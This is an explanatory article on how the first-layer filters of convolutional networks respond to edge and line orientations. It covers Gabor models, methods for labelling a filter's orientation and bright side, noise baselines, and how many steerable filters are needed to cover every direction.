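# Edge and line orientations in the first-layer filters of convolutional networks, and how fully they cover the range of directions

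## What first-layer filters compute, and what it means to cover all directions

A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, whose early layers apply the same small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, at every position in the image. The first layer works directly on the pixels and has a few dozen or more filters, often between 3 and 11 pixels on a side. Their weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. After training on photographs, many filters look like short striped patches, either light on one side and dark on the other or light in the middle with dark flanks. Such a filter outputs a large number where the image has an edge or line at a particular angle, and smaller numbers elsewhere.

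The angles in a layer might form a short list, such as horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals, or they might spread over the whole circle. People mean several things when they ask which is true, and the answer can depend on the meaning. Distinguishing these meanings takes some arithmetic.

### One filter and one edge

*Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, has a convenient example in its section *Convolutions for Images*: an image of 6 rows and 8 columns in which the middle four columns are black (0) and the rest white (1). Every row reads

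1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

Take a filter with just two weights, (1, −1). Lay it over the first two pixels, multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it, and add: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Then move one pixel to the right and repeat. The seven positions give

0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

The result is zero wherever the image is flat, white or black, because the two weights cancel. It is 1 where white gives way to black and −1 where black gives way to white. This sliding multiply-and-add is convolution. (Mathematicians reserve the word for a version that first turns the filter by 180°. Networks skip the turn, which here would swap the 1 and the −1, so anyone who reads angles off the weights needs to know which version the software uses.)

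If the edges run horizontally instead, the same filter gives zero everywhere, because pixels side by side are always equal. A diagonal edge is harder to tell from a vertical one. Each row of a diagonal staircase still contains one jump from white to black, so the two-weight filter gives 1, as before. A filter that is longer along the edge separates angles better. For example, a filter made of three stacked copies of (1, −1) gives 3 on the vertical edge but only 1 on the 45° staircase, whose jump shifts by one column in every row.

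A first layer usually passes its results through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output above becomes

0 1 0 0 0 0 0

and the black-to-white edge has vanished. To register that edge the layer needs a second filter, (−1, 1), whose output after the ReLU is 0 0 0 0 0 1 0. Two filters like these, each roughly the negative of the other, form an opposite pair. Most layers also add a learned constant, the bias, before the ReLU, and this sets how good a match has to be before anything gets through.

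Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between readings. At a stride of 2, the layer in the example keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which all hold zero, so it misses both edges. Wide filters prevent this. The first layer of AlexNet, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), used a stride of 4, but its filters were 11 pixels wide, so neighbouring windows shared seven columns.

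A colour image has three channels, which are grids of pixel values for red, green and blue. Each filter has a separate grid of weights for each channel, so an AlexNet filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The layer adds the products from all three channels into a single number. A filter responds to brightness if its three grids match, and to a change of colour if they have opposite signs. Each filter produces one map of results, which becomes one channel of the next layer's input. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, producing 290,400 outputs.

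### The Gabor function

Learned filters have many more weights than two, and their stripes tend to fade towards the rim. The standard model for such a patch is the Gabor function, a sinusoidal wave faded out by a Gaussian (a bell curve):

w(x, y) = A exp(−(x′² + g²y′²) / 2s²) cos(2πf x′ + φ)

x′ = x cos t + y sin t

y′ = −x sin t + y cos t

Here w is the weight at the point (x, y), where x is measured to the right and y upwards from the centre of the filter. The coordinates x′ and y′ describe the same point in axes turned anticlockwise by the angle t. The wave varies only along x′, so the stripes run along y′.

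- A is the overall strength of the weights.
- s, the standard deviation of the Gaussian, sets the size of the patch.
- g, the aspect ratio, sets its length: the patch is 1/g times as long as it is wide. Petkov and Kruizinga (1997), in *Computational models of visual neurons*, quote measured values between 0.23 and 0.92 for brain cells and use 0.5 themselves.
- f is the frequency of the wave in cycles per pixel, so 1/f is the width of one bright and one dark stripe together. The product of s and f decides how many stripes fit in before the patch fades; Petkov and Kruizinga set it to 0.56.
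- φ is the phase, the position of the wave within the patch.

The angle t causes the most confusion, because it gives the direction across the stripes, not along them. At t = 0° the wave runs from left to right, the stripes are vertical, and the filter responds to vertical edges, which run at 90°. The angle of the edge is therefore t + 90°, minus 180° if the result is 180° or more. The sign of the rotation can also cause confusion, because sources differ on it. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, rotate the axes as above, while Petkov and Kruizinga rotate them the other way. The two conventions are equivalent if Petkov and Kruizinga's y increases downwards, as it usually does for rows of pixels. Otherwise, theirs turns an angle of 30° into 150°.

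Phase decides what kind of feature the filter responds to. At 0° the cosine peaks in the centre, giving a positive stripe with negative flanks. This is a line filter, and its weights stay the same when it turns by 180°. At ±90° the cosine becomes a sine, positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other. This is an edge filter, whose weights change sign under the same turn. Other phases give mixtures, since

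cos(2πf x′ + φ) = cos φ cos(2πf x′) − sin φ sin(2πf x′)

so that a phase of 45° combines a line wave and an edge wave in equal amounts. For upright stripes (t = 0°) the four pure cases are these:

| Phase | Kind of filter | Preferred feature | Orientation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | line | bright vertical line | 90° | none |
| 180° | line | dark vertical line | 90° | none |
| −90° | edge | vertical edge, bright on the right | 90° | 0° |
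| +90° | edge | vertical edge, bright on the left | 90° | 180° |

The labels describe only what a filter responds to most strongly. Petkov and Kruizinga point out that a symmetric filter responds strongly to a matching bar but also responds to other things.

### Orientation and direction

The last two columns of the table give orientation and direction, which are different angles. Orientation is the angle along which an edge or line runs, measured anticlockwise from horizontal. It has a range of 180° because a line looks the same after half a turn. Direction is the angle in which brightness increases, perpendicular to the edge, and it has a range of 360°. A vertical edge that is bright on the right and one that is bright on the left have the same orientation but opposite directions.

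In the formula, adding 180° to t replaces x′ by −x′, which has the same effect as reversing the sign of the phase. At phase 0° nothing changes, so a line filter has an orientation but no direction. At phase 90° the result is phase −90°, the negative of the original filter, so an edge filter has both an orientation and a direction. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, an edge filter with no opposite partner does not respond to half of the edges along its orientation.

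A set of filters can therefore cover every orientation but only half of the directions. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) required first-layer filters to remain Gabor functions throughout training. It used a standard set of starting values, with five frequencies, eight values of t from 0° to 157.5° in steps of 22.5°, and phases drawn at random between 0° and 180°. These values of t space the orientations evenly. But for every phase strictly between 0° and 180°, the formula puts the positive side of the filter's edge component opposite to where t points. All the edge components therefore start with their bright sides in the same half of the circle, at directions from 180° to 337.5°, although training can move them.

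### From cat cells to learned filters

Physiologists found oriented filters in the brain long before anyone trained a network to produce them. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the first area of the cat's cortex to receive visual signals. One cell fired strongly when a narrow vertical slit of light fell on the right part of the retina, but a horizontal slit through the same spot had no effect. Mapping with small spots of light showed that the cell was excited by light in a long vertical strip and inhibited by light on either side, so a horizontal slit covered a little of the excitatory strip and more of the inhibitory flanks.

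Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple", meaning that a map of the excitatory and inhibitory regions was enough to predict the response. The regions were separated by straight parallel boundaries. Many of these cells had a narrow centre and two flanks, as a line filter does. Another 17 had two regions side by side and responded best to a boundary between light and dark. Whether they fired when the light came on or when it went off depended on which side was bright. Hubel and Wiesel saw no sign that any orientation was more common than the others, which is an early answer, for cats, to the question of coverage.

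In 1985, John Daugman proposed two-dimensional Gabor functions as a formula for these maps. Jones and Palmer (1987) tested the formula on simple cells in cats and concluded that it described most of their spatial properties reasonably accurately. They also found that phases were spread uniformly, so edge and line filters in their sample were the ends of a continuum rather than separate kinds. Petkov and Kruizinga cite evidence for and against such a continuum, and their own model uses only the four pure phases. Their model cell applies a Gabor filter and then sets negative values to zero, so apart from an adjustment for contrast it does the same thing as one filter and its ReLU in a network. Mély and Serre note that derivatives of a Gaussian, which describe the slope of a bell curve and how that slope changes, also fit simple cells very well.

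In all these models a person chose the formula for the filters, whereas Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton let AlexNet learn its filters through training. They filled its first layer with small random numbers and trained the whole network to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The 96 resulting filters included many tuned to an orientation and a stripe width, along with coloured blobs. They split the network across two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each, and one half became largely indifferent to colour while the other became largely specific to it. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

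The AlexNet paper's evidence for orientation was a picture of its 96 first-layer filters and a sentence about it. The paper did not report how the angles were distributed, which is hard to judge from a picture. A textbook chapter, *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, still describes the filters as oriented edge and frequency detectors beside colour-opponent blobs. Their large size has not lasted, and lecture notes from Imperial College London say that other researchers have since shown it to be unnecessary.

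### Three questions in one

A layer with 96 filters has at most 96 preferred angles, so the set of directions is always finite. People who ask whether the filters span discrete directions usually want to know one of three other things.

Someone who asks whether the filters cover all directions may be asking whether the preferred angles cluster around a few values, such as horizontal and vertical. A layer can be heavily clustered and still have no large gap, for example if 60 filters are at those two orientations and another 36 are spaced every 5°.

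Coverage can also mean sampled coverage, which is how completely the filters' own angles fill the circle. For example, 96 filters spaced evenly between 0° and 90° are not concentrated at any one angle, but they leave half of all orientations without a filter. The more broadly each filter responds, the larger a gap can be before it matters. Petkov and Kruizinga quote a typical bandwidth of about 40° for simple cells. If a filter keeps at least half of its peak response within 20° of its preferred angle, eight evenly spaced orientations are more than enough, because no edge is more than 11.25° from the nearest one. For edge filters followed by a ReLU, sixteen filters are needed for the same spacing, one for each direction.

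The third possibility concerns whether the linear span of the filters, meaning all weighted sums of them, contains a filter at every angle. Two edge filters made from the first derivative of a round Gaussian, one vertical and one horizontal, are enough, because weighted sums of them reproduce the same filter at any angle. Filters with this property are called steerable. Sampling orientations well does not guarantee this coverage. For example, no weighted sum of eight long, narrow Gabor filters spaced 22.5° apart exactly reproduces the filter turned by 11.25°.

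The span describes the weights, but the next layer receives only the output of the ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero. With a single filter those responses are lost, but if the layer also has a filter with the opposite weights, the next layer can recover them by subtracting one output from the other. In the black-and-white example, subtracting 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 from 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 gives 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, the first filter's output before the ReLU.

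## How to label a filter by orientation and side

A label for a first-layer filter consists of an orientation and, if the filter responds to edges, a direction. The five common labeling methods agree on a clean striped patch but can disagree on a messy one. Some can return only a few angles, which makes them poorly suited to testing whether the filters themselves have only a few orientations.

This section uses two 3 × 3 filters as examples. In both, x runs to the right and y runs upwards from the centre, so the top left weight is at (−1, 1). The first, a diagonal edge filter, has the rows (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, −1, 0) from top to bottom. The second, a vertical line filter, has three identical rows, (−1, 2, −1).

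### The edge part and the line part

Several of the methods read only part of a filter, so it helps to split the filter first. Any filter w is the sum of an even part, which a 180° turn leaves unchanged, and an odd part, whose signs the same turn reverses:

even(x, y) = [w(x, y) + w(−x, −y)] / 2

odd(x, y) = [w(x, y) − w(−x, −y)] / 2

If the energy of a filter is the sum of its squared weights, the energies of the two parts add up to the energy of the whole. The odd share of the energy, written β², therefore runs from 0 for a pure line filter to 1 for a pure edge filter:

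β² = odd energy / (odd energy + even energy)

The ratio comes from *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025), which illustrates it with the two-weight filter (0, 2). The filter's even part is (1, 1) and its odd part is (−1, 1). Each part has an energy of 2, so β² is 0.5.

In two dimensions, Frija-Altarac and Toews use a stricter definition of "even". They average each weight over the eight positions reached by changing the signs of x and y and by swapping them, and count the remainder as odd. A quarter turn changes the vertical line filter, so half of its energy counts as odd and β² is 0.5. Under the definition based on a 180° turn, β² is 0. Shukla and Toews (2026) average in a similar way in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information*. Values of β² from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. The values below use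 the 180° turn.

The average weight also affects the result, because a constant is even. Adding 1 to every weight of the diagonal edge filter lowers β² from 1 to 12/21, or 0.57, although the edge is just as clear. Subtracting the mean before labeling a filter as an edge or line filter removes this effect.

A shift of the pattern within the grid matters even more. Three rows of (−1, 1, 0) make a good detector of vertical edges, but the step lies half a pixel left of centre. The even part of each row is (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and the odd part is (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives a β² of only 0.25. The method would label this a line filter unless it also estimates where the pattern is centred.

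### Matching to compass masks

The simplest method compares the filter with a set of templates, called compass masks, that point in known directions. The 0° mask, bright on the right, has three rows of (−1, 0, 1). Moving its eight outer weights one place anticlockwise gives the 45° mask, with rows (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0). Further moves give the other six masks.

A filter's score with a mask is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights, divided by the square root of the product of their energies. The score is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an exact negative. Without the division, masks with large weights would be chosen too often. The diagonal edge filter scores 0.94 with the 45° mask, 0.71 with the 0° and 90° masks, and 0 with the 135° and 315° masks. Its direction is therefore 45°, and its orientation, at right angles to that, is 135°.

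The vertical line filter scores 0 with all eight masks, because the masks are odd and the filter is even. Labeling it requires line masks, in both bright and dark versions.

Compass masks recover the side and are easy to use correctly. But eight masks can return only eight directions, with errors of up to 22.5°, so a histogram of the labels has at most eight spikes even if the filters are spread evenly. More masks reduce the error but produce more near-ties. For example, *Convolutional Networks for Image Processing by Coupled Oscillator Arrays* (2014) used the same kind of multiplication to compare a fragment of a photograph with 24 Gabor templates of 7 × 7 weights, and four templates stood out as closest.

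### The gradient angle

A better estimate for an edge filter comes from treating its weights as heights and asking which way the surface slopes. Multiply each weight by its x and add up the results, then do the same with y. The direction is

direction = atan2(sum of y·w, sum of x·w)

where atan2 is the standard function for the angle of a point around the full circle, given its vertical and horizontal coordinates. This is the direction in which the best-fitting flat plane rises most steeply. Adding 90° gives the orientation, as with the Gabor angle t.

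For the diagonal edge filter, both sums are 6. The angle of the point (6, 6) is 45°, so the direction is 45° and the orientation is 135°. If every weight changes sign, both sums become −6 and the direction becomes 225°. Adding 90° gives 315°, which is the same orientation as 135°.

For the vertical line filter both sums are zero, as they are for every even filter. Its orientation comes from a formula with squares:

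orientation = ½ atan2(sum of 2xy·w, sum of (x² − y²)·w)

The multipliers 2xy and x² − y² encode twice each weight's angle around the centre. Weights directly above and below the centre, at 90° and 270°, therefore count as the same angle, as they should for a line. For the vertical line filter, the 2xy sum is 0 and the x² − y² sum is −6. These give a doubled angle of 180°, so the filter's orientation is 90°.

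| Filter | Sums of x·w and y·w | β² | Direction | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal edge | 6, 6 | 1 | 45° | 135° |
| Diagonal edge, signs reversed | −6, −6 | 1 | 225° | 135° |
| Vertical line | 0, 0 | 0 | none | 90° |

The formula for lines assumes a bright centre. If the signs of the vertical line filter are reversed, it detects dark vertical lines, but the formula gives 0°, which is wrong by 90°. The fix is to reverse the signs of any line filter with a negative central stripe before labelling it.

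Small grids also bias the result. On a 3 × 3 grid, only the corners count towards the first sum, and they are further from the centre than the other outer weights, which pulls intermediate orientations towards the diagonals. For example, a filter whose weights are exactly (x² − y²) + 2xy should be labelled 22.5° but is labelled 38°. Dividing each sum by the sum of its squared multipliers (16 for the first, 4 for the second) corrects this case.

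The gradient angle works well when a filter has one light and one dark side, but it can fail when the filter has extra stripes. A 5 × 5 filter with five rows of (1, −2, 0, 2, −1) has a clear step in the middle, bright on the right, but the outer stripes cancel the slope, so the sum of x·w is zero. With slightly stronger outer stripes, the label would point left. It is not obvious that the label should point right, either, because the filter gives an output of 5 both for an edge through the centre that is bright on the right and for an edge 1.5 pixels to the right of the centre that is bright on the left. Since the filter slides over the whole image, it will respond to both kinds of edge. The side is therefore a much less informative label for a filter with many stripes than for a plain step.

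### Fitting a Gabor function

Fitting a Gabor function handles extra stripes properly because the function includes them. The fit adjusts the angle t, phase, frequency, size and other parameters to minimise the squared differences between the function and the weights. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) used a standard curve-fitting routine to do this for the 64 first-layer filters, each 7 × 7, of a network they had trained on small greyscale photographs. The fit gives the centre of each pattern as well as its angle, so an off-centre step is not mistaken for a line.

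The fitted phase φ separates edge filters from line filters. With φ between −180° and 180°, Bertoni and colleagues called a filter odd if |φ| was between 45° and 135°, and even otherwise. The odd part of a Gabor function is proportional to sin φ and the even part to cos φ, so for a filter with several stripes β² is about sin² φ, which equals 0.5 at the thresholds. This approximation is less accurate for filters with few stripes. For example, if the standard deviation of the Gaussian is only a fifth of the wavelength, a phase of 45° gives a β² of about 0.40.

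Bertoni and colleagues then ordered the odd filters by angle over 360° and the even ones over 180°. Odd filters need the full circle because two of them can lie along the same line but have opposite sides bright. Even filters have no such direction, so 180° is enough. For display, they multiplied even filters with a negative centre by −1, so their pictures do not show which filters detect bright lines and which detect dark ones.

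The fitted angle t gives the side only after the parameters are put in a standard form, because more than one set of parameters describes the same filter. Adding 180° to t and reversing the sign of φ leaves the filter unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of the strength A and adding 180° to φ. With the formula given earlier, one safe procedure is to make A positive, bring φ into the range from −180° to 180°, and read the direction as t if φ is negative and as t + 180° if φ is positive.

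The formulas also differ between papers. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) describes θ as the orientation of the edges that the filter enhances, but its formula produces vertical stripes at θ = 0, so θ points across the edge. The formula also subtracts the phase where others add it, so a phase of 90° puts the bright side on the right instead of the left. In *A geometric model of multi-scale orientation preference maps via Gabor functions* (2017), θ runs along the edge, so copying angles from one paper to the other would rotate every filter by 90°.

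Curve fitting can also settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess, so it is worth trying several starting angles. A bigger problem is that it may overfit. A Gabor function with an adjustable centre has eight parameters and a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, so a close fit is weak evidence that the function describes the filter's real structure. A close fit to a 7 × 7 filter, which has 49 weights, is much stronger evidence. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, used a simpler model with a round Gaussian and fitted only its width and the two components of the wave's frequency.

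### The peak of the Fourier spectrum

The Fourier transform rewrites a filter as a sum of waves, each with a frequency and an angle, and its magnitude gives the strength of each wave. Hadji and Wildes explain that for a Gabor function, the magnitude peaks at the frequency of the function's own wave and falls off around it. The angle of the peak gives t, and adding 90° gives the orientation. This method needs no curve fitting, so it is a quick way to process thousands of filters or to find a starting point for a Gabor fit.

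The magnitude of a filter's Fourier transform doesn't show which side of an edge is bright. Reversing the sign of every weight swaps the bright and dark sides and reverses the sign of the transform, but leaves its magnitude unchanged. Because the weights are real numbers, every peak in the magnitude has another of equal height on the opposite side of zero frequency, and the magnitude gives no basis for choosing between them. Edge and line filters with the same stripes also have nearly the same magnitude. In their review of models of the visual cortex, Mély and Serre describe a use for this property in the energy model of complex cells, which respond to an edge whichever side is bright. The model squares and adds the responses of filters that differ only in phase. With two phases 90° apart, the result measures the local amplitude spectrum and stays the same when light and dark are swapped.

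The phase of the full transform does contain the side. If x and y are measured from the centre of the filter and the transform uses the usual minus sign in its exponent, an edge filter's values at its two peaks are imaginary, one negative and one positive. The filter's direction is the direction of the negative peak.

The grid of frequencies causes a worse problem, because an ordinary discrete transform has only as many frequencies as the filter has weights. For a 3 × 3 filter these lie along only four axes, 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, so every filter is given one of those four labels, which may not even be the nearest one. The transform of the diagonal edge filter is exactly zero at the 45° frequency and equally strong at 0° and 90°, so the filter is wrongly labelled as one of those two. Placing the filter in a much larger grid of zeros before the transform solves this by bringing the frequencies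 closer together. The highest peak of the diagonal edge filter then appears at 45°, with a frequency of about 0.21 cycles per pixel. A non-zero mean can cause trouble here too, by moving the highest peak to zero frequency, which has no angle.

### The response to rotated edges or gratings

Physiologists cannot read the weights of a brain cell, so they present edges, bars or gratings (striped patterns) at many angles and record how strongly the cell responds. A graph of response against angle is called a tuning curve, and the angle at its peak is the cell's label. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014) explains how to measure these curves and what can go wrong. In that paper, "direction" means the direction in which the pattern moves, but the same arithmetic applies to the direction in which brightness rises.

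This test is easy to run on a network. For example, we can apply the diagonal edge filter to a brightness step through its centre, with 1 on one side, 0 on the other and ½ on boundary pixels. As the step rotates 45° at a time, starting with the bright side on the right, the filter outputs 3, 4, 3, 0, −3, −4, −3 and 0. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to 0, leaving positive outputs of 3, 4 and 3 at 0°, 45° and 90°.

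Two numbers summarise the curve. Draw an arrow for each angle, as long as the response, add the arrows end to end, and divide the length of the sum by the total of the responses:

direction selectivity = |sum of R(θ) exp(iθ)| / sum of R(θ)

orientation selectivity = |sum of R(θ) exp(2iθ)| / sum of R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the response at angle θ, and exp(iθ) is an arrow of length 1 pointing at that angle. The second formula doubles the angles so opposite directions reinforce each other. The diagonal edge filter scores 0.82 for direction and 0.40 for orientation. Its summed arrow points to 45° for direction and 90° for orientation. Halving the 90° gives 45°, the angle across the edge. A score of 1 would require a response at only one angle, so broad tuning lowers the orientation score even when the preferred angle is clear.

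A tuning curve, unlike the weights alone, includes the effect of the bias. With a bias of −3.5, the same filter would respond only to the 45° edge, with an output of 0.5. A curve also works for layers whose weights are hard to interpret. *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020) showed moving waves to a network that estimates motion, and used a grid search to find the wave that each filter in a deep layer responded to most strongly. It then modeled the rest of the response using a Gabor function with a ReLU.

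The curve shows a filter's side if the test patterns are edges. It does not if they are gratings and the experimenter tries every position of the stripes and keeps the best response, because this gives the same information as the Fourier magnitude. Edges that always pass through the centre don't work for testing line filters. The vertical line filter gives zero for all of them, so it has to be tested with bars or off-centre edges.

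The spacing of the tested angles also limits precision. Brain cells respond noisily, so Mazurek and colleagues recommend at least eight repetitions at 45° steps, or four at 22.5° steps, to judge how selective a cell is for direction. A network filter gives the same output each time it sees the same image, so one presentation is enough and the steps can be small. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* used 5° steps for its artificial units. Fitting a smooth, single-peaked curve to the responses locates a peak that lies between two tested angles.

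### Coordinates, colours and averages

Many labelling errors can occur with any method. If someone uses an image's row numbers, which increase downwards, as y in the gradient formula, the diagonal edge filter gets a direction of 315° instead of 45°, and an orientation of 45° instead of 135°. This mistake mirrors every filter's label but leaves horizontal and vertical orientations unchanged, so it is easy to miss in a layer where most filters have those orientations.

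If the software rotates a kernel by 180° before applying it, the filter's orientation stays the same, but its side is the opposite of the one its weights suggest. *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020), a guide for medical imaging, lists filter orientation and the direction of convolution as a key cause of disagreement between programs, and recommends checking them with a test image whose layout is known. For a network, an image that is dark on the left and bright on the right will work, since a filter labelled 0° should give a positive response to it.

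Readers may misread a correct angle if they use a different coordinate system, and Mazurek and colleagues note that their field has no standard one. They measure angles clockwise from a horizontal bar moving upwards, while others measure anticlockwise from a vertical bar moving right. Mazurek and colleagues advise printing a small picture of the stimulus next to the angle.

A colour filter has three grids of weights, which may differ in orientation or direction. Suppose the red grid is the diagonal edge filter, the green grid is its negative, and the blue grid is all zeros. Adding the grids to get a grey filter gives zero everywhere, so a strongly oriented filter is left out of the survey. Labelling the grids separately gives 45° for red and 225° for green, which are opposite directions with the same orientation. The orientation label is still valid, but "bright side" has no meaning here,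 so it is better to say that the filter responds to edges that are redder towards the upper right. If the grids also differ in orientation, the filter needs more than one label.

Round blobs have to be removed before counting angles, because they have no orientation but the formulas still return one. For a perfectly round blob, both sums in either formula are zero, and most software defines atan2(0, 0) as 0°. The gradient formula then gives every such blob an orientation of 90°, and the line formula gives 0°, so a group of blobs can look like a preference for vertical or horizontal. In practice, blobs are slightly irregular and their labels are arbitrary. When Bertoni and colleagues removed an extra filtering step from the front of their network, they got round filters mixed in with the oriented ones, so the problem arises in ordinary networks.

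Another common error is to average orientations as ordinary numbers. Lines at 10° and 170° are both nearly horizontal, but their ordinary average is 90°, which is vertical. The correct procedure is to double the angles, add them as arrows, and halve the angle of the result. Here the doubled angles are 20° and 340°, their sum points to 0°, and the average orientation is therefore 0°, which is horizontal. *Preference for concentric orientations in the mouse superior colliculus* averages the preferred orientations of brain cells this way. Directions should be added as arrows without doubling, but opposite directions then cancel out.

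### Telling a label from noise

Every method returns an angle, even for random weights. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference and measured its selectivity with a traditional index, which compares the response at the best angle with the response at right angles to it. The index came out at 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no selectivity, because the "best" angle was just the one where noise had raised the response most. Adding the responses as vectors gave a much smaller value, though still not zero. Each label for a trained filter should therefore come with a measure of fit and the value that random filters achieve on that measure.

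For the gradient angle there is an exact version. Subtract the mean from the weights and compute the share of the remaining energy that the best-fitting plane explains:

share = [(sum of x·w)² + (sum of y·w)²] / (sum of x² × remaining energy)

where the sum of x² runs over all positions in the grid and is 6 for a 3 × 3 filter. The diagonal edge filter scores 72 / (6 × 12) = 1. If the weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, a filter with n weights scores 2/(n − 1) on average, and its chance of scoring above s is (1 − s) to the power (n − 3)/2. For 3 × 3 filters the average is 0.25, and one random filter in 20 scores above 0.63. For 7 × 7 filters the average is 0.04, and the same fraction scores above 0.12.

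Small filters are therefore hard to judge one at a time. The equivalent test for lines uses the multipliers 2xy and x² − y², each corrected for its size as above. The vertical line filter scores 0.5 on this test because half of its energy lies in a round pattern with a bright centre. One in eight random 3 × 3 filters scores at least that high. For a layer of small filters, comparing the whole set of scores with those of a random set makes more sense than relying on any one label.

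The usual measures of how well a Gabor function fits a filter are the correlation between the two and the typical size of their difference. Bertoni and colleagues kept the 48 filters with the highest correlations, which averaged 0.93. Hadji and Wildes reported the root-mean-square difference, whose median in AlexNet's first layer was below 0.04. For comparison, they added noise to a perfect filter, and noise of about 6% of the range of its values produced the same difference. The filters with the worst fits were flat or had no visible structure. The difference is measured in the units of the weights, so a filter with tiny weights has a small difference whatever its shape, unless the filters are first scaled to the same energy.

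Neither figure shows how well pure noise would fit. A few thousand random filters of the same size, fitted with the same program from the same starting points, provide a baseline. The test then accepts only trained filters that fit better than, say, 95% of the random ones. Shuffling the weights within each trained filter is a good alternative, because it keeps the values and changes only their arrangement. Blurring the noise until it is as smooth as the trained filters gives a stricter baseline, because smooth noise often contains something that looks like an edge.

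The distribution of angles also needs to be compared with that of random filters. If the weights are independent and normal, the sums of x·w and y·w are independent and have equal variance, so the gradient directions are spread evenly around the circle. An untrained layer with enough filters would therefore appear to cover every direction. An even spread of labels is evidence about learned filters only if the labels have first passed a test of how well they fit the filters.

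## How many filters are needed to reach every direction

A weighted sum of two edge filters can produce the same filter at any angle. If a ReLU follows the filters, at least four are needed. Both cases require more filters if each one responds to a narrower range of angles. These numbers come from algebra, so they hold for any network, trained or not.

### Steering an edge filter

Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, explained how to make a filter at any orientation from a weighted sum of a few fixed ones, which they called basis filters. The simplest example uses the slope of a round Gaussian. Apart from a constant factor, its two basis filters are

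e0(x, y) = x exp(−(x² + y²))

e90(x, y) = y exp(−(x² + y²))

The first is bright on the right (direction 0°) and the second is bright at the top (direction 90°). Turning e0 anticlockwise by an angle t replaces x by x cos t + y sin t. The Gaussian is round, so the turn does not change it. The turned filter is therefore

et = cos t × e0 + sin t × e90

At t = 30°, the two weights are 0.866 and 0.5. At t = 180°, they are −1 and 0, which gives the negative of e0, so combinations of the two basis filters cover both contrast polarities of an edge at every orientation.

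The same weights combine the outputs of the filters. Suppose e0 gives 4 at some position in an image and e90 gives 3. The filter at 30° would give 0.866 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.96 there, so it need not be applied. The pair (4, 3) is the gradient of the smoothed image, an arrow of length 5 that points at 36.9°, the direction in which brightness rises fastest. A filter in that direction gives 5, and a filter turned away from it by an angle d gives 5 cos d.

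Line filters need a third basis filter. The second derivative of the Gaussian, with its sign reversed so that the centre is bright, is (1 − 2x²) exp(−(x² + y²)), which responds to bright vertical lines. After a turn by t, the part in front of the Gaussian becomes

cos² t × (1 − 2x²) + sin² t × (1 − 2y²) − 4 cos t sin t × xy

The first two terms are the vertical and horizontal line filters. Without the third term, equal amounts of these two give 1 − x² − y², which is a round blob with no orientation rather than a diagonal line filter. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) point out in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* that none of the eight "master key filters" that summarise one family of trained networks resembles the xy term. Weighted sums of these eight filters can approximate first derivatives in every direction, but second derivatives only along the two axes.

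The three basis filters can also be rotated copies of the line filter. In his doctoral thesis, *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, Freeman (1992) places the copies at 0°, 60° and 120° and gives each one a weight of [1 + 2 cos(2(t − tj))] / 3, where t is the angle of the desired filter and tj is the angle of the copy. A filter at 30° is two thirds of the first copy plus two thirds of the second, minus one third of the last.

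### Why narrower tuning needs more filters

To find the number for other filters, follow the weights around a circle centred on the middle of the filter, and plot them against the angle φ. Turning the filter by t slides this curve along by t. The curve is a sum of waves with whole numbers of cycles per turn, and a wave with k cycles slides according to the rule

cos(k(φ − t)) = cos kt × cos kφ + sin kt × sin kφ

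Each wave in the curve therefore requires two basis filters. A constant part requires only one, because sliding does not change it. The first derivative has a one-cycle wave, so it needs two filters, while the second derivative has a constant part and a two-cycle wave, so it needs three. Freeman shows that no smaller set works, whatever the shape of the basis filters.

A curve with a narrow peak contains many waves, just as a short click contains many sound frequencies. For the nth derivative of a round Gaussian, turning a straight edge or line by an angle d from the preferred angle multiplies the response by cosⁿ d, so the peak narrows as n increases. The last column below gives the full range of angles over which the filter keeps at least half of its peak response.

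| Derivative | Cycles per turn | Filters needed | Width at half height |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 120° |
| Second | 0, 2 | 3 | 90° |
| Third | 1, 3 | 4 | 75° |
| Fourth | 0, 2, 4 | 5 | 66° |
| Eleventh | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 12 | 40° |

Matching the 40° bandwidth of a typical simple cell with this family takes the eleventh derivative and twelve basis filters.

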